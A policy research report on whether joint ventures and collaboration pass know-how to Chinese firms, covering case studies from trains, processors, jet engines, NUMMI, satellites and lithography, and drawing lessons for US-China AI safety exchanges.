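A spillover is know-how that reaches a firm without anyone selling or licensing it. Jiang and colleagues looked for spillovers across Chinese industry, using government records of all joint ventures from 1998 to 2007. Foreign companies tended to choose Chinese partners that were already large, productive and inventive. The economists therefore compared each partner with similar firms that had no joint venture, and followed the same firms over time, to avoid mistaking these existing advantages for learning.

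Productivity and patenting rose at the Chinese partners after a venture began. They also rose at other Chinese firms in the same industry and at firms that sold to joint ventures. Firms in the same region but a different industry benefited less. The partners usually gained most from American, German and British companies, which were among the most advanced.

The clearest figures come from *China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2019), which summarizes an earlier version of the research. The joint ventures were about 30 percent more productive than other Chinese firms. Their Chinese parents also did better than average, but by less, which could mean that foreign companies protected some of their secrets. Spillovers to other Chinese firms accounted for around 10 percent of those firms' productivity growth, and most came from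 ventures with American partners.

Foreign companies that owned their Chinese operations outright produced spillovers about as large as those from joint ventures. So a company could teach its Chinese competitors a great deal even without a Chinese partner. This fits the modest effect that Bai and colleagues found in carmaking, since they counted only the extra learning that came from shared ownership.

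Spillovers within industries also grew after China joined the WTO and relaxed its demands on foreign companies. Jiang and colleagues think foreign companies brought better technology once they had more confidence in China's rules. If so, China may have learned more by reassuring foreign companies than by forcing them to share. But the rules on trade, ownership and patents all changed at around the same time, so it is hard to attribute the growth to any one of them.

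### One company's deal, other companies' losses

American companies entered these ventures knowing that some of their technology would leak. *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) argues that a venture could make sense for the company and still be bad for the United States. It quotes a former Tesla executive on American firms that invest in China: "They don't care if all their US competitors lose."

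The economists matched 176 Chinese firms that formed a joint venture with 692 similar firms that did not. Four years later, the firms with ventures had sales 27 percent higher than they would otherwise have had, and their patents had moved closer to the foreign partner's fields. The economists also compared industries between 1999 and 2012. For each additional percentage point of growth in an industry's sales from foreign-owned operations and joint ventures, sales grew 0.09 points faster at a typical Chinese firm in that industry and 0.11 points slower at an American one. American firms in these industries also hired fewer people, invested less and spent less on research.

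Choi and colleagues tested whether foreign investors had preferred industries in which American manufacturing was already declining. They used Japanese and Korean investment in India to identify industries that were attracting foreign money for reasons unconnected with the United States or China. The estimated effects were larger with this method, which makes the link more believable, but a change in technology that affected the same industries everywhere could still explain part of it.

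The economists then built a model of the two economies. Each country has a leading firm and smaller firms in each industry. An American leader can form a venture with the Chinese leader and receives 54 percent of the profit. The venture makes the Chinese leader more likely to catch up completely, at a rate of 15.4 percent a year instead of 2.4 percent, and the smaller Chinese firms then learn from it. The American leader takes its resulting future losses into account and can charge the Chinese partner a fee for what the partner will learn.

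The smaller American firms receive none of that money but face the same stronger Chinese rivals. Suppose the leader expects to gain $10 million from a venture after counting its own losses, while its smaller American competitors expect to lose $15 million. The leader will go ahead, and American companies as a group will be $5 million worse off. American workers can also lose, because production moves to China and wages fall.

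The table shows what the model predicts for several policy changes. A gain of 1.2 percent means people would be as well off as if they consumed 1.2 percent more every year.

| Change | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No new ventures from 1999 | +1.2% | −10.3% |
| No new ventures from 1999 where the American leader is far ahead | +1.3% | −10.3% |
| Ventures continue, but partners learn nothing directly from them | +3.2% | −5.3% |
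| No new ventures from 2025 | −0.7% | −2.5% |

The 1999 ban would have reduced the leading American firms' profits by 22 percent, raised those of smaller firms by 4.9 percent, and raised real wages by 2.9 percent. But Americans would have consumed less than with the ventures for about 20 years, and more after that.

Even in 1999, there was a better policy than a ban. In another version of the model, leading firms must compensate smaller American firms for their losses, so they form fewer ventures and the United States gains 1.7 percent. Adding a ban to this rule makes the country worse off, because the remaining ventures are mostly worthwhile. Choi and colleagues admit that the rule might be hard to enforce.

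### Why the technology gap matters

A Chinese manufacturing worker produced about 8 percent as much value as an American one in 1999 and 38 percent as much in 2020. A joint venture can teach a Chinese firm a lot when the firm is far behind, which hurts its American competitors, but the firm has less left to learn as it catches up. American companies still profit from Chinese customers and lower costs, so by 2025 a ban on joint ventures would lose the United States more than it protected.

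Companies do not consider the potential loss to the United States when they choose their ventures. In the data, as the model predicts, ventures are more common in industries where the technology gap is wide, because a Chinese partner with more to learn will pay more. Private bargaining therefore leads to the most sharing in the industries where the United States has the most to lose.

For AI, this suggests that an American lab gives up the least when it shares a method that Chinese labs have almost worked out themselves. But Chinese labs would have the most reason to ask for help where they were furthest behind. Any leak would also hurt other American labs, so the lab negotiating an exchange should not be the only one to judge whether it is worthwhile.

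### How far to trust the model

Within the model, the finding that a 1999 ban would bring a gain is fairly robust, but the size of the gain varies with the assumptions. It falls from 1.2 percent to 0.39 percent if firms cannot respond by changing how much they innovate, and to 0.73 percent if consumers value the extra choice of products that ventures bring. The result also depends on the smaller American firms having substantial sales to lose. If each industry had only one important American firm, that firm would bear nearly all the harm from the leak and would have good reason to avoid a bad deal.

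A bigger simplification is that China can get advanced technology only from the United States in the model. German and Japanese carmakers formed many of the most important ventures, so an American ban might have sent Chinese firms to them instead. Choi and colleagues point out that the model could also understate how much a ban would reduce technology transfer. American and Japanese companies may have rushed to sell technology to China before a competitor did, and if the Americans had stopped, the Japanese would have had less reason to hurry.

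The model also assumes that the Chinese government would not have responded to a ban, for example by spending more on research. It counts only consumption, so it leaves out any added harm from a transfer that strengthened China's military, which is a serious omission for AI. The results support the point that leaks matter more when the gap is wide, but the exact percentages should not guide a decision about AI labs.

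### Did ventures weaken Chinese firms' own innovation?

A firm that can rely on a partner's technology has less reason to develop its own. In Choi and colleagues' model, leading Chinese firms do less of their own research when they have joint ventures. After a ban they do more, but not enough to make up for what they no longer learn from Americans. Foreign competition can have a similar effect. According to slides for *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2019), productive foreign firms take customers from local ones, which reduces the local firms' profits and innovation.

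The history of the car industry partly supports this view. Volkswagen's Shanghai venture began in 1984, but its Chinese parent, SAIC, did not launch its Roewe brand until 2006. According to Bai and colleagues, the managers of state-owned carmakers cared more about meeting production and sales targets than about building technical skill. Few of these carmakers launched their own brands until the central government made this an explicit goal in 2004 and offered tax incentives for research.

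However, Jiang and colleagues found that Chinese partners patented more after a venture began, as did Choi and colleagues. Both sets of findings can be true, because a patent may cover a small improvement to a partner's technology, so a firm can file more of them while putting off the harder work of designing a whole product. Ventures probably made Chinese firms better at what they were already making and, at least in carmaking, gave them an excuse to delay becoming independent.

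How much a firm learns also depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to understand and use the know-how it comes across. The state-owned carmakers of the 1980s had very little, since they had built hardly any passenger cars. The leading Chinese AI labs have far more, so they would probably learn more from a partner than the carmakers did, and sooner.

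## Why did some joint ventures pass on decisive know-how and others not?

The car studies give an average for one industry, and individual ventures can differ widely from it. Chinese train makers spent nearly a decade on failed prototypes, then bought foreign designs and were producing high-speed trains within three years. General Motors ran a factory with Toyota and had every chance to watch how it worked, but ten years later it still could not get its other factories to work the same way. Those two ventures, along with one in computer processors and one in jet engines, help explain when a partner gains decisive know-how.

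### Why some knowledge is hard to copy

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they keep their balance. The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in the early 1970s, when he interviewed scientists who were trying to build a new type of gas laser whose design was already in print. None had managed it from the published papers alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser.

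Contact with a more skilled firm helps only if the learner can follow what that firm is doing. *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, argues that a firm's ability to learn from others depends mostly on what it already knows. A firm's own research therefore helps it learn from other people's inventions as well as produce its own.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli applied these ideas to weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleships within a few years. A century later, China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive hacking and a global market in components. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that building it takes long experience, spread across large organisations, that stolen blueprints do not supply.

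High-speed trains are complex too, yet China mastered them quickly because the manufacturers agreed to teach it the technology. It did not have to steal the designs and work out how to use them.

### High-speed trains

China first tried to build its own high-speed trains. The China Star reached 321 kilometres an hour in trials, but its bearings overheated at top speed and it needed too many repairs, according to *Heading Off Track* (2021), a report highly critical of Chinese industrial policy from ITIF, a Washington think tank. In 2004 the railway ministry invited foreign companies to bid for orders totalling about 200 trains. The winners had to transfer key technology to a Chinese partner and let the trains carry a Chinese brand. The terms also covered later improvements and required that the Chinese companies eventually be able to manage without their partners, according to the Jamestown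 Foundation, an American research organisation.

Kawasaki of Japan, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada shared the first $1.4 billion of train orders. Siemens of Germany missed that round but supplied a design later. Kawasaki's consortium delivered three finished trains and six more as kits, then helped its partner, Sifang, build 51 more in China. It also trained dozens of Chinese engineers in Japan, some of whom later helped set up Sifang's factory in Qingdao. Alstom trained more than 500 people and handed over more than 25,000 documents.

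*International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) reports that engineers from both sides typically adapted an existing train to Chinese conditions under these contracts. The foreign company provided blueprints, manufacturing instructions and training, but withheld the design principles and supporting data. A blueprint might give the thickness of an axle, for example, but not the tests that showed how thick it needed to be. Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why" and had to work out the reasons themselves before they could design a different train.

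The government brought in 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 laboratories to help the train makers. Lin and colleagues estimate that patent applications rose by 42 percent in the cities and technical fields that received foreign technology. The rise was still 20 percent when they left out the train makers and their direct suppliers. Cities with strong university research in related fields gained more, even if no local company had received foreign technology, which suggests that universities spread the know-how between cities.

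By 2010 Sifang's factory was producing more than two trains a week. The company described its newest model as entirely its own work, while executives at Kawasaki said most of the Chinese trains were nearly identical to theirs. Experts cited by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's journal, thought China had at best combined its partners' technology, not surpassed it. In 2016, twelve years after the first contracts, China introduced the Fuxing, which it says uses only Chinese technology. The World Bank reported in 2019 that CRRC, the state company that now owns the main factories, made 31 versions of high-speed trains at a third to a half of the foreign price.

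The high-speed rail contracts did pass on decisive know-how, since China had failed without it. Jia Limin, the head of China's high-speed rail innovation programme, said in an article by Hu for a Chinese business school that China "couldn't achieve anything" without its foreign partners, but also that those partners would not share any core technology. Both statements can be true, because foreign companies gave China a working train and people who could explain how to build it, and China's own engineers supplied much of the rest.

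Kawasaki says its contracts allowed China to use the technology only within China. Fortune (2013) reported that Kawasaki had come to regret the partnership and planned to sue for patent infringement. But by 2021, ITIF had found no reports of foreign companies bringing such cases. A partner's promise to limit how it uses know-how is hard to enforce once it can build the technology without help.

Some of the knowledge that did not take hold concerned safety. Zhou Yimin, a former senior official in the railway ministry's high-speed department, said in 2011 that the newer trains went faster only by "eating into the safety tolerances" of the foreign originals. Alstom recommended running its trains at 200 kilometres an hour, but the ministry ran them at 250 and skipped recommended maintenance, which led to technical problems. The ministry already had Alstom's recommendations, so fuller documents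 would not have helped.

### AMD's processors

The American company AMD designs processors, the main chips in computers and servers. In 2016 it agreed to license designs to a Chinese partnership called THATIC for $293 million plus royalties. The deal produced two companies, and AMD owned 51 percent of one and 30 percent of the other, Hygon, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*. The licence covered complete server processors from the first generation of AMD's Zen design, according to heise online's *Hygon C86-5G*. Hygon sold its version under the name Dhyana.

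The US government later changed its mind about the deal. AMD says it briefed the defence and commerce departments from 2015 onwards, that no agency objected, and that the commerce department told it the technology was not restricted. It also says it took steps to stop anyone from reverse-engineering the designs to develop later generations. In 2019, however, a retired general who had served on the National Security Council accused AMD of handing over "the keys to the kingdom" (Fortune, 2019). That June the government put the venture on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying technology to listed organisations without a licence.

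AMD had already decided not to license its next design, Zen 2, as its chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed in 2019 (Tom's Hardware, *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*). After the listing, AMD also stopped giving technical support. When it joined the Shanghai stock exchange, Hygon (2022) told investors that it could still use the licensed technology and had developed its later products itself.

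Ten years after the deal, Hygon has launched a server processor with 128 cores, the units that do the computing, up from 32 in its first model. Each core handles four tasks at once, up from two in earlier models. The number of cores is a poor guide to a chip's speed or power use. Hygon has not published the core's design, as 3DTested's *Chinese chipmaker readies 128-core, 512-thread CPU with AVX-512 and 16-channel DDR5-5600 support* notes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of AMD's work remains in it. TechRadar's *Chinese CPU vendor swaps AMD Zen architecture for homegrown one* nevertheless describes the processor as a complete break with AMD's design.

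Hygon's sales, which are easier to check, grew from 2.3 billion yuan in 2021 to 14.4 billion yuan in 2025, when the company spent 4.6 billion yuan on research and development, according to Quartr's investor summary *Hygon Information Technology* (2026). The licence gave Hygon a product to sell almost at once, and the company then paid for years of engineering to develop successors. AMD probably passed on decisive know-how, though other Chinese companies were also developing processors, and one of them might have taken Hygon's place if AMD hadn't licensed its technology.

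### Jet engines

In 1974 General Electric (GE) and the French company Snecma formed an equal joint venture, CFM International, to make airliner engines. GE wanted to use the core of an engine it had developed for an American bomber. The core, which is the hardest part of an engine to design, compresses air, burns fuel in it and drives the rest of the engine. The US government had at first refused to let GE export the technology. It relented in 1973, after President Nixon discussed the matter with President Pompidou of France, and GE agreed to build the core in the United States and ship it to France.

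Snecma designed and made the fan at the front and the low-pressure turbine at the back. Snecma and GE had to agree on how the parts would fit together, but Snecma did not need to know how GE had designed the core. Ten years later, their engine went into service on a new version of the Boeing 737. Snecma had become a major supplier to airlines and still depended on GE for the core.

Snecma's engineers would have understood the core if GE had shown it to them. The company had built fighter engines for decades, and it later developed its own cores for a French fighter and a small Russian airliner. GE could protect its know-how because the engine divides neatly into parts, and GE kept the most sensitive part in its own factories.

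China has had much less success with airliner engines than with trains. Chinese companies have made parts for Western engines for decades, but when China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023, its engines came from CFM. No group of foreign engine makers has taught China to design a complete engine the way foreign train makers taught it to build complete trains. Engines also run closer to the limits of their materials than trains do, so China would probably still have had less success with engines even if foreign makers had been willing to teach it.

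### The factory that General Motors could not copy

In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened a closed GM factory in Fremont, California, as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). GM wanted to learn how Toyota built better cars in less time. Helper and Henderson (2014) report that in 1986 GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 hours of work for a standard set of assembly tasks on one car, while Toyota's Takaoka plant needed 16. Framingham had 130 assembly defects per 100 cars, compared with 45 at Takaoka.

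Before the Fremont factory closed, more than a fifth of its workers were often absent without an excuse, and the union had over 1,000 unresolved grievances. Toyota rehired the union's leaders, and 99 percent of the new assembly workers were former employees. The factory then matched Toyota's Japanese plants in quality and productivity, so neither Japanese culture nor better workers explained Toyota's success.

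Toyota seems to have hidden little of what happened inside the factory. The plant became the best documented of Toyota's American factories, according to *Designed for Learning*, an article in MIT's management journal. GM's managers could walk around it, work there and take notes, but GM struggled to use what they learned.

Toyota's workers could pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the whole production line. Installing a cord is easy, but nobody can list in a manual exactly which problems justify stopping the line. Workers have to believe that the boss won't punish them for stopping it, and the boss has to trust their judgement. Helper and Henderson call such understandings relational contracts, because they depend on a continuing relationship and can't be fully written down. GM had treated its workers as interchangeable and had trouble building that trust.

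According to a summary of Inkpen's *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures* (2008), GM first tried to import individual tools such as the cords, but these worked only where people were already organised in teams. The first advisers to return from NUMMI were isolated because their colleagues did not understand what they had learned or agree that GM needed it.

Researchers disagree about how badly the venture failed as a way for GM to learn. Bai and colleagues, in the 2022 draft of their car study, call it a "famous fiasco" and say that GM's effort to spread Toyota's system was largely unsuccessful even after two decades. But Inkpen (2005), in *Learning through alliances*, found that GM had steadily improved and that knowledge from NUMMI was a key reason. By then GM was sending managers to work at the plant, had an office to organise the learning and had built a network to spread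 it. The two accounts mostly differ over how quickly GM learned. Ten years after the venture began, GM had gained little from it outside Fremont. It did learn later, but Chevrolet's quality rankings did not begin to approach Toyota's and Honda's until 2012, three years after GM went bankrupt.

### Five possible explanations

Five conditions might explain why know-how passed in some ventures and not in others. Most were present to some degree, so the table gives a rough judgement of each.

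| Condition | Trains | Processors | Jet engines | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partners shared design work | partly | one generation of designs | yes, except the core | no |
| The know-how could be written down | mostly | mostly | partly | only a little |
| The learner could absorb it | yes | yes | yes | not at first |
| Foreign sellers competed | strongly | somewhat | somewhat | no |
| Staff moved or trained together | yes | little on record | yes, but not on the core | yes |
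| **Decisive know-how passed within ten years** | **yes** | **probably** | **not for the core** | **no** |

The best-supported explanation is absorptive capacity, the recipient's ability to understand and use what it is shown. Chinese engineers had already built trains that nearly worked, so they knew which problems to solve. Hygon's backers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies with experience in high-performance computing. GM, by contrast, had plenty of money and engineers, but its organisation could not use what those engineers saw. Between 1980 and 1985 it spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than the combined market value of Toyota and Honda at the time.

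Absorptive capacity is much easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. In 1984 most people would have expected GM to learn quickly. Twenty years later, executives at Siemens and Kawasaki expected Chinese train makers to take many years, perhaps decades, to become serious competitors. A lab that relies on its own estimate of how much a rival can absorb could easily be wrong too.

Sharing design work also seems to affect how much know-how passes between partners, depending on which part they design together. Snecma worked on the design of a whole engine for years without learning how to make GE's core. In the train contracts, "joint design" meant adapting a finished train, and the recipients still had to work out why it had been built that way. For an American lab, deciding what to work on jointly is therefore at least as important as deciding whether to work jointly.

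Written knowledge is faster to pass on, but NUMMI shows that it is not enough when the learner also has to change its habits. The train makers sent people along with their documents. Hygon may be a partial exception, because a processor design consists largely of files that engineers can read, simulate and modify. But Hygon still had AMD's technical support for its first three years.

The two clearest cases of learning, the trains and GM's eventual improvement, both involved contact between staff. This fits the finding that workers who changed jobs carried about a third of what Chinese carmakers learned from their partners. But GM's first advisers also spent time at NUMMI and could not pass on what they knew when they returned. Sending a few staff to a partner can achieve little if their colleagues at home don't want to learn from them.

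Unlike the other four factors, competition among sellers explains why companies agreed to share know-how but doesn't make the learner any better at using it. Siemens and Kawasaki feared that if they refused China's terms, a competitor would accept. The Central Japan Railway Company stayed out because its chairman thought China wanted all the technology for free, but China got Japanese trains from Kawasaki anyway. At NUMMI, Toyota shared its methods without this pressure.

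Four cases are too few to settle how much each condition matters. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four ventures can cover at most four of them. NUMMI lacked several conditions, so it cannot show which missing condition held GM back. The cases also cannot rule out other causes. For example, China bought far more high-speed trains than any other country, and the constant orders gave its factories practice that no contract could have provided.

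### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft Research Asia, though not a joint venture, is the closest precedent in AI. It trained researchers in China, let them publish and did not require them to stay. Its former staff spread widely and include its first head, Kai-Fu Lee; Wang Jian, who built up Alibaba's cloud computing business; and Tang Xiaoou, who co-founded the image-recognition company SenseTime. They left with experience of running a first-rate research group, which is harder to get from published papers than any single technique. Nobody has measured how much they added to Chinese AI. Some would have learned the same things at American universities, and others might never have returned to China without the laboratory.

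The laboratory's best-known contribution to the rest of the world is the residual network. A neural network processes data in a series of layers, and deeper networks ought to be able to learn more, but beyond a certain depth they did worse, even on the examples used to train them. In 2015 Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun found a simple solution, which was to add the input of a group of layers, *x*, to what those layers produced, *F(x)*. The output became *x + F(x)*, so the layers had to learn only the change, *F(x)*, instead of the whole output. If no change was needed, the layers could learn to produce zero, and the input would pass through unchanged.

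They used this method to train a 152-layer network, which won that year's main image-recognition contest. Other researchers could adopt the method within days because its crucial step fits on one line. Two years later, Google's researchers built the same kind of connection into the transformer, and it is still standard in large language models in both the US and China.

It is hard to say which country gained from the four inventors' work. Kaiming He went to Facebook's AI laboratory and later to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Zhang and Sun joined the Chinese company Megvii, and Ren co-founded Momenta, a Chinese company that develops self-driving software. The method was available to everyone, but most of the people who had worked out how to find it stayed in China.

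### What carries over to AI safety exchanges

Joint ventures and safety exchanges both bring rivals' skilled staff into contact, so tacit knowledge can leak in either. They differ a good deal in other ways, and some lessons from joint ventures apply to safety exchanges better than others.

The train makers, like the carmakers, learned gradually over years of joint production. A safety exchange involves no joint production, so it would avoid most of this learning. The lesson from GE's engine core still applies and may be easier to follow, since an American lab can give Chinese testers structured access to a model and keep everything else to itself. If the two labs trained a model together, even a small one built only for safety research, the work would be much more like the train contracts.

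**Weights can be copied whole.** They can be sent over a network, unlike Kawasaki's factory, so the slow pace of most technology transfer is no reason to expect weights to spread slowly. The closest parallel is Hygon's licence, which gave the company a finished design to sell while it learned to develop its own. Someone who obtained a model's weights could use the model even sooner, because they would have nothing to manufacture.

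Gilli and Gilli's argument about complexity still applies to some of the know-how behind a model. Keeping thousands of chips working on one training run for months involves many small decisions that affect one another, and a team that has never done it would struggle with written instructions alone. The leading Chinese labs, however, have done it. The argument also does not apply to simple ideas, such as adding a layer's input *x* back to its output, which a competent rival could use after hearing them once.

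Chinese carmakers typically needed about ten years to learn from their partners, but a leading Chinese AI lab can try a new technique within a week. Carmakers learned little from short contacts, but that does not mean a short visit to an AI lab would be harmless. A two-year staff exchange could span several generations of models.

A company also gives away less by sharing if it moves on quickly. AMD licensed one generation of processors and kept the next for itself. A lab could similarly share the safety methods it used on an older model, as long as it has really moved on from them. But a method's age is a poor guide to its value. The idea of adding the input back in is eleven years old and still in use.

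The train makers gave up so much know-how because they were competing for huge orders. A safety exchange aims to reduce risk and offers no such orders, so American labs should feel less pressure to share more than they intended. That pressure could return if China linked safety talks to something the labs wanted, such as permission to sell to Chinese customers. Labs and governments would do well to keep safety talks separate from commercial negotiations.

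Toyota lost nothing when GM could not copy it. But if an American lab shares a good safety practice and a Chinese lab fails to make it work, both countries remain exposed to the risk. Some practices are hard to transfer for the same reason as Toyota's cord. A rule that any engineer may halt a training run that looks dangerous is useless if engineers expect to lose their jobs for using it. Teaching a lab to use such a rule may take long visits and personal trust, which are also the hardest parts of an exchange to control.

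Techniques that a short document can fully explain avoid much of this conflict. The United States could describe early locks for nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union partly because they were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. For a more complicated technique, an American lab would have to decide how much of its reasoning to include. The train makers withheld their reasoning because it would have helped China design the next model. A lab that withheld the reasoning behind a safety technique would protect more of its know-how, but the Chinese engineers using the technique would not know when it was likely to stop working.

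## When has refusing to collaborate cost influence, and when has it worked?

An American lab that worries about leaks could refuse to work with Chinese labs. A common objection is that refusal only gives away influence. That is true if the other side can soon build the technology or buy it elsewhere, and the refuser also loses something by staying out, such as sales, a say over technical standards, or sight of what the other side is doing.

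Refusal delays the other side if it can't get the technology any other way, though the refuser may lose a lot. If the refuser loses little, refusal may be pointless but does no harm. The Central Japan Railway Company, for example, may have lost little by refusing to sell trains to China, since Kawasaki took the orders instead and came to regret it.

People can also easily blame a refusal for something the other side had already decided to do, so any judgment about a refusal's effect depends on a guess about what would have happened without it.

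### Satellites as munitions

In March 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites from its list of dual-use goods to its munitions list, according to the Department of Commerce. Congress had ordered the change after American companies helped investigate the 1996 failure of a Chinese rocket. The move put satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for exporting weapons. The rules also covered American parts in foreign satellites, so a French company needed American permission to sell China a satellite that contained one.

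In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they had no parts covered by ITAR, the US arms export rules. A Chinese rocket launched the first of them in 2005, according to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020). The Space Review reported that Chinese satellite operators stopped buying anything subject to the US rules and chose European satellites instead.

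American manufacturers' share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005, according to a 2007 government study cited by Hoffner. The Space Review gives a fall from 83 to 50 percent, and Breaking Defense gives one from about 70 percent to less than 30 percent by 2008. These estimates differ too much to be measuring the same thing, but they all show a steep decline.

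Estimates of the lost sales differ as well. An industry association claimed $21 billion in lost revenue between 1999 and 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. In the 2007 study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or about $600 million a year. That was 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales but only around 1 percent of its revenue, because the industry sold mostly to American customers.

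The US government eventually decided that treating all commercial satellites as munitions did not work. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that foreign buyers could get equivalent satellites from other countries, none of which had such a rule. As buyers avoided American parts, the United States also learned less about what those countries were developing. In November 2014 a reform moved most commercial satellites back to the dual-use list but kept the ban on sales to China, which covers any foreign satellite with even a minor American part.

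Hoffner doubts that the rule caused much of the decline. By 2013, with the rule still in force, the American share had risen to 69 percent, higher than before 1999. The industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order, so some of the revenue in the early 2000s came from orders placed before the rule. The collapse of the telecommunications boom also bankrupted some American space companies. State Department investigators found that the best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite had contained American parts all along, and by 2013 its maker had dropped the product line.

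The timing makes it hard to blame the rule for the first part of the fall. But a later government survey found between $988 million and $2 billion in lost foreign sales from 2009 to 2012, when the American share was recovering. The rule probably reduced American companies' sales without taking away their lead for long. Satellite Today (2000) warned that it might be impossible to say exactly how much of the decline was due to the controls.

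The benefit is even less certain. The government studies did not try to measure how much the rules slowed China's space industry, and Hoffner calls for research into it. The hidden American parts suggest that China's European supply was less secure than it looked. The United States could have avoided much of the cost by refusing China without making it harder to sell satellites to allies, as it did after 2014.

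### NASA and China's space station

In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China or on hosting Chinese visitors. The law allows exceptions if NASA certifies that an activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology, and the FBI must now review each certification. It does not apply to meetings of several countries or to most other agencies. The American military, for example, still warns China when objects in orbit might collide.

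In *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025), Dan Hart, a former space executive, argues that shutting China out strengthened its resolve to build its own space station, Tiangong. Dean Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy, replies that China had planned a station since 1992, when its leaders approved a three-stage human spaceflight programme. The Jamestown Foundation's *Tiangong-1 Launch Makes China's Space Station Plans a Reality* also dates the approval to 1992.

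Cheng is right about the station. The Chinese government approved its construction in September 2010, the year before the American law, according to China Daily's *Programs' origin began at symposium in Hebei*. China had expressed interest in joining the International Space Station in 2007, so earlier American reluctance may have contributed, but by then China had been planning its own station for 15 years.

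The law has mostly prevented contact, though NASA has obtained some exceptions, for instance to let American scientists study lunar samples that a Chinese probe had brought back. It also discussed with its Chinese counterpart how to observe the landing site of another Chinese probe. Brian Weeden, a space policy specialist, told The Space Review that the law does not prohibit cooperation "but the effect of it has been to prohibit it". Hart says the paperwork and the risk of a political row discourage NASA's leaders from proposing joint projects.

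One of Hart's examples concerns safety. The US and China have both signed a treaty that commits them to help astronauts in distress. But a Chinese astronaut could not supply oxygen to an American one without the right connector and pressure setting, which engineers need to work out together beforehand. Sharing a connector design would reveal very little about how to build a spacecraft.

Without the law, China would probably still have built Tiangong, and the two countries might have had a few joint missions and compatible rescue equipment. Chinese participation in the International Space Station would have been less likely than these, because export controls already covered nearly all space technology and the Chinese military's large role in the space programme would have remained an obstacle. Because of those export controls, the law added little protection.

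The loss of contact may matter more in future. The International Space Station is due to retire around 2030, and if no commercial station is ready by then, China's Tiangong could be the only station with a permanent crew, according to Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026). Other countries would then have to ask China for any long stay in orbit.

The Trump administration has proposed a rule that would in effect extend the NASA restriction to all federally funded scientists. The rule was due to start in December 2026, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which cited the Washington Post. It could stop university researchers with federal grants from working with Chinese colleagues on AI safety, even on findings that both sides planned to publish.

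### Lithography machines

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML has produced them commercially. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. The United States has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. In October 2023 it extended the restrictions to ASML's better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines (Asia Times, 2026).

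This refusal has delayed China, because China had no other seller and could not soon build the machines itself. Seven years later, China has an EUV prototype that has not made any chips, James (2026) reported in August in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source, one of the machine's main components, and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

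One of those experts, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are useless, which would mean China still badly wants the machines.

China is further along with immersion DUV machines, which pass the light through water to print finer patterns. They can make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same silicon several times. In June, Low and colleagues forecast that China would produce the machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. A month later, a state-backed company in Shanghai had reportedly begun mass production, with the first machines due at three Chinese chipmakers by the end of the year. ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent in a day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

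The forecast could still turn out to be right. Li (2026) described the new machines as a step towards limited commercial use in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. James reported that China makes about five a year, while ASML makes 130. But Chinese engineers have surprised outsiders before, including Siemens and Kawasaki with trains.

Refusal probably sped up China's work on its own chipmaking machines. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to try an unproven local machine, and without customers a local manufacturer gets little practice. So the restrictions gave the United States some years of advantage but also encouraged China to end it sooner. The restrictions also depended on Dutch cooperation. If another country had been willing to sell equivalent machines, China could have bought them, as it bought European satellites.

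The effect on AI has been smaller than on chipmaking. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes a limit to what Chinese chipmakers can do with older equipment. But smuggled and rented chips, along with distillation, have helped keep Chinese AI models within months of American ones, while China's lithography machines are many years behind ASML's.

| Refusal | Could China get the technology anyway? | What the refusing side lost | What it gained |
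|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellites, from 1999 | largely, from Europe | some sales and some sight of buyers' plans | unknown |
| NASA's work with China, from 2011 | yes, it was already planning a station | joint projects and contact between engineers | little beyond existing export controls |
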